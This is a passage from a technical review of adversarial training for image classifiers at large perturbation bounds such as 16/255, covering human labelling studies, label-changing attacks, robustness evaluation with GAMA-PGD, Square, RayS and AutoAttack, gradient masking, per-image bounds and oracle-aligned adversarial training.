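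*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had already found a similar bias in people who saw each image only briefly. But forced choices can exaggerate agreement between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement fell close to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. The two-version experiment partly avoids this problem, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when the question changed from "cat" to "truck".

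A simpler test in the same study matters more for label conflict. People who only had to name the object in a single image made few errors even at 16/255. At 32/255, people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the experimenters turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. So a perturbation from an ordinary network rarely changes the label of a reasonably large picture, even at twice the bound at issue.

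### Large perturbations that a network ignores

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) introduces a method that makes a change of at least a given size to an image while keeping the network's prediction correct. This reverses the usual attack, which looks for a small change that alters the prediction. The network kept the same prediction for every image at every size tested, with almost full confidence.

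In a pilot study, five people labelled perturbed CIFAR-10 images at the original 32 by 32 pixels and could answer "cannot tell". The perturbation sizes are L2 norms, which the second column converts into a typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value.

| L2 size | Typical change | Human accuracy | With random noise of the same size | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% |
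| 2.5 | 12/255 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 23/255 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37/255 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 16 | 74/255 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

On these images, a perturbation with an L-inf bound of 16/255 can have an L2 norm of at most about 3.5, which falls between the second and third rows. People's accuracy seems to start falling near that norm. But each entry for the perturbed images is based on only 12 to 19 answers, and the confidence interval for the 63% runs from 42% to 84%.

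The images at the bottom of the table are mostly unreadable rather than recognisable as another class, so they aren't invariance-based examples. At a size of 5, people named a wrong class in only five of 19 answers. Borji also made these images by lowering the network's loss, while adversarial training uses an attack that raises it. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a network can confidently name an object people can't see than that training at 16/255 involves wrong labels. Adversarial training did not help. A network with 45% robust accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack kept its answer on these images as readily as an undefended one.

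### What this implies at 16/255

If the small panel of Bartoldson and colleagues was right about the deceptive images, at least 2.8% of CIFAR-10 test photographs have a recognisable member of another class within 8/255, and therefore within 16/255. The true share at 16/255 is probably higher, because they searched only within 8/255 and were trying to fool the network, not people. Tramèr and colleagues cite two further results from 2018. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 at 25/255, and Co and colleagues made a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print at 16/255.

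This makes label conflict at 16/255 likely for some images, but it doesn't show that label conflict causes the large drop in clean accuracy. On MNIST at a bound of 0.4, a person could change the label of 88% of the digits, yet Shaeiri and colleagues' network still had 98% clean accuracy at that bound.

Perturbations made with ordinary networks hardly change what people see, so label conflict should be rare early in training, before the network becomes robust. Label conflict is therefore a poor explanation when the training loss never starts to fall from random weights. It better explains why a network that does learn loses accuracy.

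None of these studies measured how often people give a new label to CIFAR-10 images that PGD produces at an L-inf bound of 16/255 during adversarial training, and that rate would decide the matter. Addepalli and colleagues claim that at this bound gradient attacks on robust networks change the object, while Square leaves it recognisable, but their evidence is example pictures. Having people label training images saved at several stages, with clean and random-noise versions for comparison, would measure the rate and test the claim about gradient attacks. The labellers would need a "cannot tell" option, because training a network to call a clear picture of a deer a frog will probably make it worse at recognising deer, while training it to call an unreadable blur a frog need not.

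## Attack tests: measuring robustness when some attacks change the true label

Robust accuracy compares a network's answer on an attacked image with the label of the original photograph. If the attack changes what the picture shows, this can count right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. In this table, the original photograph is always of a frog:

| What a person sees after the attack | Network's answer | Usual score | Score against the oracle label |
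|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Frog | Right | Right |
| Frog | Deer | Wrong | Wrong |
| Deer | Deer | Wrong | Right |
| Deer | Frog | Right | Wrong |
| Nothing recognisable | Deer | Wrong | No score |

A weak attack causes a different error, a score that is too high. When tested at 16/255, the ResNet-18 that Addepalli and colleagues trained with AWP at 8/255 scores 74.42% under a one-step black-box attack, 46.16% under a one-step attack that uses its gradients, 28.51% under Square and 19.66% under GAMA-PGD. But a tester who chooses a stronger attack to avoid this error may change the true labels of more inputs.

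Addepalli and colleagues can't collect human labels for every attacked image, so they compromise by using different attacks at each bound. At 8/255, where they assume that labels don't change, they use the strongest gradient attacks. At 16/255, they mainly use Square and RayS, which don't need gradients. None of these tests detects the error in the fourth row of the table.

### How the attacks find their images

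*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced GAMA-PGD, a form of PGD that lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network shown a frog gives "frog" 0.5 and the next-highest class, "deer", 0.3, the margin is 0.2. The network misclassifies the image once the margin falls below zero. An extra term in the loss uses the network's output on the clean image to steer the attack towards better gradient directions.

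AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD with different losses. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and Square. According to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), some of these attacks fail badly on some networks, but at least one always works well. Even attacks with similar success rates often fool a network on different images. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so a tester can't weaken it by choosing bad ones.

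Square sees only the scores that the network gives each class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a random search. It tries to lower the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

$$f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

At each step, Square picks a small square at a random position in the image and changes the colours inside it by the full bound. At 16/255, for example, it might raise the red values in the square by 16 and lower the green ones by 16. It keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes. Addepalli and colleagues allow 5,000 queries per image.

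RayS uses even less information, only the class that the network predicts. It searches along straight lines from the original image for the point where the prediction changes (Chen 2020, *RayS*), using binary search. If the prediction has changed at a distance of 32/255, for example, the attack tries 16/255 next, then 8/255 if the prediction has changed there too, or 24/255 if it hasn't. Addepalli and colleagues found RayS weaker than Square, even with 10,000 queries. Using both attacks lowers the AWP network's accuracy at 16/255 to 27.20%, from 28.51% with Square alone.

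### Do Square and RayS preserve the true label?

Addepalli and colleagues treat all images from Square and RayS as oracle-invariant because these attacks don't follow the gradients of a robust network. An earlier workshop paper by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness Beyond Perceptual Limits*, gives the same reason and illustrates it with five photographs attacked by Square. Neither paper reports a labelling study of such images, so the claim rests on the researchers' inspection of examples.

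The guess is reasonable, because random coloured squares are unlikely to form antlers. But an attack can change a label without using gradients. Tramèr and colleagues changed the human labels of MNIST digits with a program that used no network. Square also keeps the changes that lower the correct class's score. On a robust network, these may be the ones that hide the frog's real features, so Square could make some tiny pictures unrecognisable even if it rarely turns one object into another.

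Addepalli and colleagues also tried to make a gradient attack that preserves the label. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to predict whether a perturbation belongs to the image it is paired with or to another image in the batch. They then penalised the attack when its perturbation followed the shapes in its own image too closely. A larger penalty should preserve more labels, but it also restricts the attack, so if accuracy rises with the penalty, either effect could be responsible.

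### The gap between GAMA-PGD and Square

At 16/255, the AWP network predicts the original label for 2,851 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under Square and 1,966 under GAMA-PGD. At least 885 images therefore keep their original label under Square but not under GAMA-PGD. For some of these, GAMA-PGD may have found a perturbation that Square missed, so the network made a real mistake. For others, GAMA-PGD may have changed the image's true class, for example from frog to deer, and the network may have correctly predicted the new class.

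The results at 12/255 suggest that much of the gap between accuracy under Square and under GAMA-PGD comes from the difference in attack strength. At that bound, the same network scores 41.05% under Square and 33.47% under GAMA-PGD, a gap of 7.6 points, compared with 8.9 at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues regard perturbations of up to 12/255 as imperceptible. If they are right, changed labels can't explain the gap at 12/255, and the gap at 16/255 is only 1.3 points larger.

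The gap between the two attacks is more consistent with changed labels when measured as a proportion. GAMA-PGD's score is 18% below Square's at 12/255 and 31% below it at 16/255. But the advantage of a better search could also grow with the bound, and the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues found some changed labels even at 8/255.

Only human labels could separate the two causes. People would need to label the GAMA-PGD versions of those 885 or more images, as well as the clean photographs. They would also need to label the Square versions to check that those are oracle-invariant.

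The choice between Square and GAMA-PGD matters less for comparing defences than for estimating how robust each one is. Six networks, trained with PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP at 8/255 and at 16/255, rank in the same order under both attacks at 16/255, except that PGD-AT trained at 8/255 and AWP trained at 16/255 swap places.

### Low-contrast images

The bound at which an attack can change the true label varies from image to image, and Addepalli and colleagues suggest that contrast is an important reason. If a shape is 20 levels brighter than its background, an attacker with a bound of 16/255 can darken the shape by 16 levels and brighten the background by 16, leaving the shape 12 levels darker. Under the same bound, a shape that starts 120 levels brighter stays at least 88 levels brighter.

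They illustrate this with images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At the larger bounds, low-contrast images seem to change class, while high-contrast ones remain recognisable. Because many SVHN images have low contrast, they treat perturbations as imperceptible only up to 4/255 on that dataset, compared with 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

To study contrast across a whole test set, they calculate how far each pixel deviates from the average in each colour channel and select the 20% that deviate most. The image's contrast is the variance in intensity among these pixels, averaged over the three channels. They sort the images by contrast and divide them into ten groups.

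In each group, they compare their own defence, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), with AWP under white-box attacks. OA-AT's advantage grows with contrast. They conclude that OA-AT is more robust than AWP to attacks that preserve the true label, but not to attacks that change it.

The result may have a simpler explanation. A perturbation of 16/255 hides less of a high-contrast image, so both networks probably make fewer mistakes on such images. If both score close to zero on low-contrast images, neither can have much of an advantage there, whether or not any labels change. The test would be more convincing if people had labelled attacked images from each group, which would show directly whether labels change more often at low contrast.

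### An accuracy of 80% where only about 11% is possible

Shaeiri and colleagues found a clearly misleading score when they extended their MNIST network from a bound of 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, an attack can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed about 11% accuracy against all allowed attacks. The network nevertheless scored 80% under the attack used in training, which took 25 steps of 0.05.

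They then tried 1,000 steps of size 0.01, and accuracy fell to 30%. The smaller step size mattered more than the number of steps, since 2,000 steps of the original size had made little difference. If the loss rises and falls within a distance of 0.05, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss one step away. Smaller steps can follow such a surface more closely.

A third attack lowered accuracy to between 14% and 20%. PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient, so a pixel whose gradient is almost zero moves as far as any other. This attack used the gradients themselves, multiplied by 50,000, for 2,000 steps, so pixels with larger gradients moved further. It still did not lower accuracy to the level that uniform grey images would have guaranteed.

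The network seemed robust only because its gradients misled the attack, a problem called gradient masking. Shaeiri and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, whose steps were too coarse for such a large bound. When they repeated the training with 200 steps of 0.005, the final training loss was 1.2 instead of 0.6, and accuracy under the attack used in training was 30% instead of 80%. The original, coarser attack also worked against the new network. They believe that training at 0.5 should fail altogether, and would do so if the attack were accurate enough.

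### Checks for gradient masking

Before trying the smaller steps, Shaeiri and colleagues had put the network through a list of recommended checks:

- A one-step attack should do less damage than PGD.
- Accuracy should fall steadily as the bound grows, and an attack with no bound should reduce it to zero.
- Ten random restarts, or many more steps, should make little difference.
- Trying each wrong class as a target should not be much more effective than an ordinary attack.
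- Attacks without access to the network's gradients should not do more damage than PGD. They tried perturbations made with other networks, an attack called ZOO that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and 100 million random perturbations per image.

The network passed all the checks, although its score was impossible. Some of the checks were weaker than they sound. Each random perturbation moved every pixel up or down by the full 0.5. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a perturbation turns a digit grey only if it moves nearly all 784 pixels in the right direction. There is no realistic chance that 100 million random guesses would include one that does. ZOO ran with its default settings, and Shaeiri and colleagues note that it needed more tuning.

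Plots of the loss around individual images were more informative, showing sudden jumps for the network trained at 0.5 but not for the one trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the plots looked smooth for networks trained at 16/255 and 32/255 and showed signs of masking only at 64/255.

Square and RayS don't use gradients, so they can help reveal gradient masking, in which misleading gradients weaken an attack. This problem is separate from whether an attack changes the true label. On several defences that claimed state-of-the-art results, Chen found accuracy as much as 28% lower under RayS than under PGD. By contrast, at 16/255, the gradient-based attack GAMA-PGD lowers accuracy more than Square does on all six of Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP, which is evidence against severe masking.

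Changing the loss can also matter more than adding steps. On a ResNet-18 trained with OA-AT, Addepalli and colleagues measured these accuracies at 8/255:

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15% |
| PGD | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37% |
| GAMA-PGD | 100 | 1 | 51.40% |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 50.88% |

Accuracy is four points higher under a thousand restarts of plain PGD than under a single run of GAMA-PGD. GAMA-PGD and AutoAttack closely agree, which is better evidence than either PGD result that few successful perturbations remain to be found.

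### An attacker who doesn't know about the defence

Weak tests at large bounds still appear in recent work. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places four small filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and chooses one at random each time the classifier processes an image. It trains the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which makes it harder to find one perturbation that works for all four.

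Guesmi and Shafique report 62.96% robust accuracy at 16/255 with a vision transformer as the classifier. But the PGD attack in this test targets the classifier without its filters, so it simulates an attacker who doesn't know about them. Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge that such results are an "upper bound" on robustness and can overestimate security. They don't report a test at 16/255 against an attacker who knows about the filters.

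They do report one at 8/255. Here the attacker runs the image through the defence several times at each step and averages the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores the filters | 68.25% |
| Averages 5 random draws | 37.51% |
| Averages 10 random draws | 24.81% |
| Averages 20 random draws | 18.47% |

Accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped at 20 draws. The paper's main tests against an informed attacker, at 4/255, use only five draws. However, its plot of the loss surface, which is meant to rule out gradient masking, averages 128 draws. Since there are only four filters, an attacker could also compute the gradient through each one and take the exact average.

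Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. Accuracy at 16/255 against an attacker who knows about the filters therefore cannot exceed about 18%, less than a third of the reported 62.96%.

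## Changing the bound for each image, or replacing it

A change of 16/255 may make one image look like a different class but leave another easy to recognise. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, attribute the drop in clean accuracy to training with the same bound for every image. They show a CIFAR-10 bird that comes to look like a deer within 8/255, so that bound is too large for it. They also show a deer that still looks like a deer after much larger changes, so 8/255 is smaller than it needs to be for that image.

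The ideal bound for each image would be just below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable member of another class. Nobody has measured this for 50,000 training photographs, so the methods below estimate a suitable bound from a network's predictions. Two invented photographs help to compare these methods. The first shows a bird, which the network misclassifies as a deer once the attack can change colour values by 5/255. The second clearly shows a deer, which the network classifies correctly for changes up to 20/255.

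### Searching for the boundary around each image

Instance-adaptive training, the method of Balaji and colleagues, stores a bound for every training image. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds start at 8/255. In each epoch, the method revises them as follows:

1. It attacks the image with PGD at a bound 1.9/255 above the stored one. If the network still answers correctly, this larger bound becomes the target.
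2. If the network fails, the method attacks at the stored bound. If the network now answers correctly, the target is the stored bound itself.
3. If the network fails again, the target is 1.9/255 below the stored bound.
4. The stored bound moves a tenth of the way to the target.

The network then trains on a PGD image within the revised bound. If it misclassifies the clean photograph, it trains on that photograph instead.

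A stored bound can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. If the network stayed the same, the bird's bound would fall for 16 epochs and settle just below 5/255. The deer's bound would rise for 54 epochs and stop at about 18/255, where an attack with another 1.9/255 would succeed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the average bound settled at around 11/255, so the method made training harder for many images.

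An untrained network gets most images wrong, which would make all the bounds shrink at once. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin training with a few epochs at a fixed bound. Without this warm-up, a ResNet-18 had 2.4 points more clean accuracy but 3.1 points less robust accuracy at 8/255.

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) measure the distance to the decision boundary more directly. They define an image's margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They estimate it by running PGD once, then lengthening or shortening the resulting perturbation until it only just succeeds. For the bird, PGD succeeds at 8/255, so the search tries 4/255, where the network is still right, then 6/255, where it is wrong, and closes in on 5/255. The network then trains on the bird perturbed by that amount, which pushes the decision boundary away from the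 original image.

Training stops increasing an image's margin once it reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 12/255, the deer image's margin already exceeds it, so the image no longer contributes to the loss. Instance-adaptive training would keep training on it with a bound of 18/255.

Ding and colleagues prove that a suitably small training step on the shortest successful perturbation increases an image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary. They also show that when a fixed bound is larger than the margin, adversarial training only raises an upper limit on the margin, so the margin itself may not grow. Finding the shortest perturbation exactly is intractable for a deep network, so their method searches only along the direction that PGD found, and the boundary may be closer in another direction.

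### Setting the bound from a confidence score

Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, use a second classifier, the calibration network, to judge how far an attack has gone. It looks at the attacked image and computes a gap, $s$, between the probability of its top class and that of the correct class. The new bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\min\left(\varepsilon,\;\frac{\rho}{s}\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}}\right),$$

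where ρ is the gap that the method tolerates and ε is a cap, here 8/255. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the calibration network gives the attacked bird a probability of 0.7 for "deer" and 0.2 for "bird". The gap is 0.5, so the bound falls from 8/255 to 3.2/255. If the next attack produces a gap of only 0.1, the bound doubles to 6.4/255. For the clear deer, the correct class stays on top, the gap is zero and the bound remains at the cap. Yang and Xu raise ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 during training, which gradually allows stronger attacks.

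The calibration network trains only on clean images, because adversarial training shifts the robust network's own decision boundary. But it takes the robust network's internal features as input, so adversarial training still influences its output.

Yang and Xu also offer a theoretical reason for the drop in clean accuracy. Shaeiri and colleagues modelled two equally round clouds of points, for which a larger bound didn't move the best boundary. Yang and Xu consider elongated clouds, for which the best boundary is usually slanted. They find that adversarial training places the boundary at right angles to the line between the clouds' centres, as if the clouds were round, which causes more errors on clean points. Their formula for this doesn't contain ε, so it can't be right for very small bounds, where the solution must approach that of ordinary training. Their plots are more believable, since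 they show the boundary turning gradually as ε grows.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, avoid a search altogether. They take the network's prediction on the clean image and subtract the highest probability of any wrong class from the probability of the correct one. With $m$ for this difference, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_i=e^{\alpha m}\times\frac{8}{255}.$$

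For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, they set α to 0.58. If the network gives the bird a probability of 0.45 for "bird" and 0.40 for "deer", the bird's bound is 8.2/255. A deer with a probability of 0.95 for "deer" and at most 0.02 for any other class gets 13.7/255. The bound always lies between 4.5/255 and 14.3/255, and it is below 8/255 only for images that the network misclassifies before any attack.

The bird's bound is well beyond the 5/255 at which the network's answer changes. Balaji and colleagues want to avoid crossing into other classes, whereas Fakorede and colleagues want to make training examples from sturdy images harder. A second version of Fakorede and colleagues' formula, based on the spread of all the class probabilities, never goes below 8/255.

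### Stopping the attack early

Addepalli and colleagues describe two methods from 2020 that keep one bound but stop the attack early on vulnerable images. One of these, friendly adversarial training (FAT), counts how often the network misclassifies the image during the attack, and stops the attack when the count reaches a limit. If each step moves colour values by 2/255, the attack on the bird first succeeds at the third step, at 6/255, and might end there, while the attack on the deer runs to its last step.

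Adversarial training with early stopping (ATES) ends the attack once the probability of the top class exceeds that of the correct class by more than a threshold. If the network gives the attacked bird 0.5 for "deer" and 0.3 for "bird", the gap is 0.2, so the attack stops at a threshold of 0.1 but continues at 0.3. Both methods raise their limits during training, so the attacks get stronger, much as they do when one bound rises for all images.

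Yang and Xu measured how far training images lay from their originals and found that FAT's images were still at the edge of the permitted range. This may be due more to the L-inf norm than to FAT, because an attack that stops early can move one colour value to the limit and leave most of the others well short of it.

### Results at the customary bound

The next table compares each method with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The percentage before each arrow is for PGD-AT, and the one after it is for the method. The MMA networks are large WideResNets, and the rest are ResNet-18s.

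| Method | Tested by | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive | Balaji and colleagues | 83.2 → 87.3 | 42.4 → 41.2 | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| MMA | Fakorede and colleagues | 86.2 → 86.3 | 51.9 → 44.5 | AutoAttack |
| FAT | Yang and Xu | 84.7 → 88.3 | 43.7 → 43.3 | AutoAttack |
| Data-adaptive | Yang and Xu | 84.7 → 88.3 | 43.7 → 44.3 | AutoAttack |
| Vulnerability-aware | Fakorede and colleagues | 84.1 → 83.8 | 48.0 → 50.0 | AutoAttack |

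Three of the methods gain about four points of clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness. Balaji and colleagues also trained ordinary PGD-AT networks at every whole-number bound from 1/255 to 8/255, and none matched their method's combination of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, their method raised clean accuracy by more, from 55.1% to 63.9%, but robust accuracy fell from 19.9% to 17.1%.

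MMA's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Ding and colleagues reported that MMA had better average robustness than standard adversarial training over a range of bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the later test, MMA was one point better than PGD-AT under 20 steps of PGD but seven points worse under AutoAttack. One possible reason is that MMA measures margins with PGD, so it may not remove shorter adversarial perturbations that PGD misses.

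Results for the same method differ between papers by as much as most of the gains from new methods. With the same architecture, PGD-AT scores 43.7% under AutoAttack in Yang and Xu's paper, 48.0% in Fakorede and colleagues' and 48.6% in Addepalli and colleagues'. FAT varies just as much. Addepalli and colleagues measured its clean accuracy at 84.4%, four points below Yang and Xu's figure, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 48.1%, five points above theirs. Training settings and the choice of checkpoint can evidently move a network along the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by about as much as a new rule does.

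Some of the gain from vulnerability-aware bounds may also come from the training schedule. Fakorede and colleagues train at 4/255 for the first 80 of their 110 epochs before they apply the formula, while the baselines follow their original recipes. The experiments with rising bounds showed that starting with a small bound can improve results even when every image has the same bound.

### Results at 16/255

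Balaji and colleagues tested their method at a larger bound on ImageNet. They used the setup of Xie and colleagues, in which each attack aims at one random wrong class, and compared instance-adaptive training with a fixed training bound of 16/255. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-152 under 1,000 steps of PGD:

| Test bound | Fixed training bound | Instance-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.3% | 67.4% |
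| 4/255 | 56.8% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 54.8% | 59.3% |
| 12/255 | 49.9% | 45.0% |
| 16/255 | 40.4% | 27.9% |

Setting a bound for each image helps up to 8/255 and hurts at 12/255 and above. A smaller fixed bound would probably have a similar effect. Balaji and colleagues did not train a network at 8/255 or 12/255 on ImageNet, so the table can't show whether setting a bound for each image was better than lowering the bound for all images.

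Addepalli and colleagues retested FAT and ATES on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a training bound of 16/255:

| Method | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 64.93% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| ATES | 66.78% | 26.50% | 32.55% |
| FAT | 75.27% | 22.93% | 29.47% |

ATES hardly differs from PGD-AT. FAT gains 10 points of clean accuracy and loses about 4 points under GAMA-PGD, a much better trade-off than TRADES gives at this bound. But FAT loses this advantage when it is compared with a PGD-AT network of similar clean accuracy. FAT trained at 12/255 has 80.27% clean accuracy and 16.18% under GAMA-PGD at 16/255, while PGD-AT trained at 10/255 has 79.38% and 18.18%.

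FAT also does worse on both measures than the AWP variant whose bound rises gradually for all images, although that network also benefited from weight perturbation.

### The network's boundary and the human one

These methods adjust training according to a network's predictions, but label conflict depends on what a person sees. A network may classify the bird as a deer after a change that nobody would notice. Instance-adaptive training then reduces the bound for that image, although every image within the old bound still shows a bird. As a result, the network gets less training on the kind of mistake that adversarial training should correct.

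The method can also make the opposite error and raise the bound too far. Suppose a network has learned to classify a frog with antlers as a frog. The attack fails to change the prediction, so the method raises the bound and the network trains on frogs with even clearer antlers. Tramèr and colleagues found networks on MNIST whose predictions stayed the same after the images had been altered enough for people to see a different digit. An adaptive bound would have grown for many of those images.

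Balaji and colleagues believe that their bounds agree well with human judgement. In their examples, images with small bounds are often ambiguous and appear to change class at 16/255, while those with large bounds stay clearly recognisable. This suggests that the network's boundary is somewhat informative about the human one, but the evidence is the researchers' own inspection of selected pictures. A labelling study could test this by showing people each image perturbed to just below and just above its assigned bound.

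Confidence on the clean image is an even weaker guide. An undefended network can classify a photograph with near certainty and still misclassify it after an invisible change. A deep network's loss can rise steeply around an image it classifies confidently and stay nearly flat around one it is unsure of. Fakorede and colleagues state a theorem that, when two images are attacked with the same perturbation size, the loss always increases more for the image with the higher clean loss. This holds for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, but not for deep networks in general.

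A weaker attack would raise clean accuracy even if no labels had changed, so better clean accuracy doesn't prove that a method has removed wrong labels from training. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether the images given smaller bounds are the ones that people relabel.

*CAT* (customized adversarial training) adjusts each image's training label as well as its bound. The other methods can only shrink the range of perturbations, which also excludes harmless ones. For example, a perturbation of 16/255 might add antlers to a low-contrast image of a frog, or it might add only random speckle. Reducing the bound to 6/255 keeps the antlers out of training, but it also keeps out speckle that strong, which the network could have been trained to ignore.

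### Measuring distance with a network

A better measure of distance might allow the speckle and exclude the antlers. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the L-inf norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of the network's internal features for image $x$, suitably scaled and taken from several layers, the attacker may use any image in

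$$\{\hat{x} : \|\phi(\hat{x})-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon_{\text{p}}\},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{p}}$ is a bound on the perceptual distance. Perceptual adversarial training searches this set for images that raise the loss and trains on them with the original labels. The set can include slight shifts and changes of colour that an L-inf bound would forbid, which answers part of the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that equal numerical distances can look very different.

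Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, against five types of attack not used in training. They counted an image as correctly classified only if all five attacks failed, and by this measure their networks were more than twice as accurate as the best alternative. This is strong evidence that a perceptual bound protects against a wider range of changes, but weaker evidence about the problem at 16/255, because they chose their bound to cover changes that people can't see.

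The perceptual bound depends on $\phi$, which is itself a neural network with the same weaknesses as any other. An attacker might find an image that looks different from the original to a person but has almost the same features, or one that looks identical but has very different features. Training within the bound would then include some images with the wrong label and leave out some with the right one.

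Addepalli and colleagues tested whether LPIPS distance separates perturbations that preserve an image's label from those that change it. They used perturbed CIFAR-10 images, treating attacks on an ordinary network as preserving the label and attacks on a PGD-AT network as changing it. Distances based on a standard AlexNet, the kind of network used in earlier work, did not separate the two sets, but distances based on a PGD-AT ResNet-18 did.

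An adversarially trained network therefore seems a better basis for the distance, but the test is partly circular. Attacks on a PGD-AT network change the features that such networks rely on, so a distance computed from those features will be large. Addepalli and colleagues also sorted the images by which network was attacked, without asking people what they saw. The result shows that the distance can be used to tell which network a perturbation was made against, which is useful only to the extent that this predicts the label a person would give.

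More recent work has tried to make the distances themselves hard to attack. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) builds $\phi$ from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so changing an image by an L2 length of $r$ moves its features by at most $r$. This guarantee holds for every attack of that size, but it weakens as $r$ grows. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial images and reported that the resulting distance was harder to attack and closer to human judgements of similarity.

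These distances partly answer the objection that an attacker can manipulate the measure, but they don't show whether the object has changed. Studies of perceptual similarity typically ask people which of two pictures looks more like a third, and a frog with faint antlers may look very much like the original frog even if people would now call it a deer. A perceptual bound is also usually the same for every image, so it can be too large for an ambiguous bird and too small for a clear deer.

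## Oracle-aligned adversarial training: the method and its tests

Most methods that adjust the bound or the distance measure change only which perturbed images a network trains on. Oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), which Addepalli and colleagues designed for bounds such as 16/255, also changes the prediction the network learns to make. Near the end of training, it alternates between two steps. In one, the attack searches for a perturbation to fool the network without making the image look like another class, and the network learns to keep its original prediction. In the other, the attack may add features of another class, and the network learns to shift its prediction part of the way towards that class.

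### Sorting images without human labels

Ideally, the network would learn from human labels for every perturbed image, but 110 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 produce more than five million, too many for people to label. OA-AT instead uses two attacks, each meant to produce a different kind of image, and assumes that they succeed.

For oracle-sensitive images, the method relies on perceptually aligned gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image has one number for each colour value, so it can be displayed as a picture. For an ordinary network, this picture looks like noise. For an adversarially trained network, it tends to follow the edges and shapes that people use to recognise the object. This fits the model of strong and weak features, in which adversarial training trains the classifier to ignore the weak ones. An attack that follows such gradients far enough should add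 some of the features of a deer to an image of a frog.

Addepalli and colleagues therefore treat images produced by a strong gradient attack on the network being trained as oracle-sensitive, and use the network's own prediction for each image in place of a human label. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues gives this some support, because people often chose the target class of perturbations made with a robust network, although it used much larger photographs and an L2 bound.

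To generate oracle-invariant images, OA-AT uses ten-step PGD with a penalty for changing what the image appears to show. Square and RayS are the more obvious choices, but they need far too many queries for use in training, and Square becomes much weaker with fewer.

### The schedule

OA-AT adds these two kinds of step to the AWP variant with a cross-entropy attack and a gradually rising bound. With a maximum of 16/255 and 110 epochs, the schedule looks like this:

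| Epochs | Bound | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 27 | 4/255 | Ordinary, with five attack steps |
| 28 to 82 | Rises from 4/255 to just under 12/255 | Ordinary, with ten attack steps |
| 83 to 110 | Rises from 12/255 to 16/255 | Alternates between the two kinds of image |

"Ordinary" here means that the network learns to give a perturbed image the same prediction as the clean one, as in TRADES. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weight β of the KL term stays at 1.5 for the first three-quarters of training and then rises steadily to 3.

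In the last quarter of training, steps alternate between the two kinds of image, so each kind gets about an eighth of the whole run. The first three quarters are adversarial training with a rising bound. Addepalli and colleagues delay the alternating steps because they regard perturbations of up to 12/255 as imperceptible. The delay also makes the network fairly robust before its gradients and predictions are used as a substitute for human perception.

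### The attack with a perceptual penalty

The penalty is the LPIPS distance between the internal features of the original and perturbed images. Addepalli and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that it matched the judgements of human annotators. In the oracle-invariant steps, the attack looks for the image $\hat x$ within the bound that maximises

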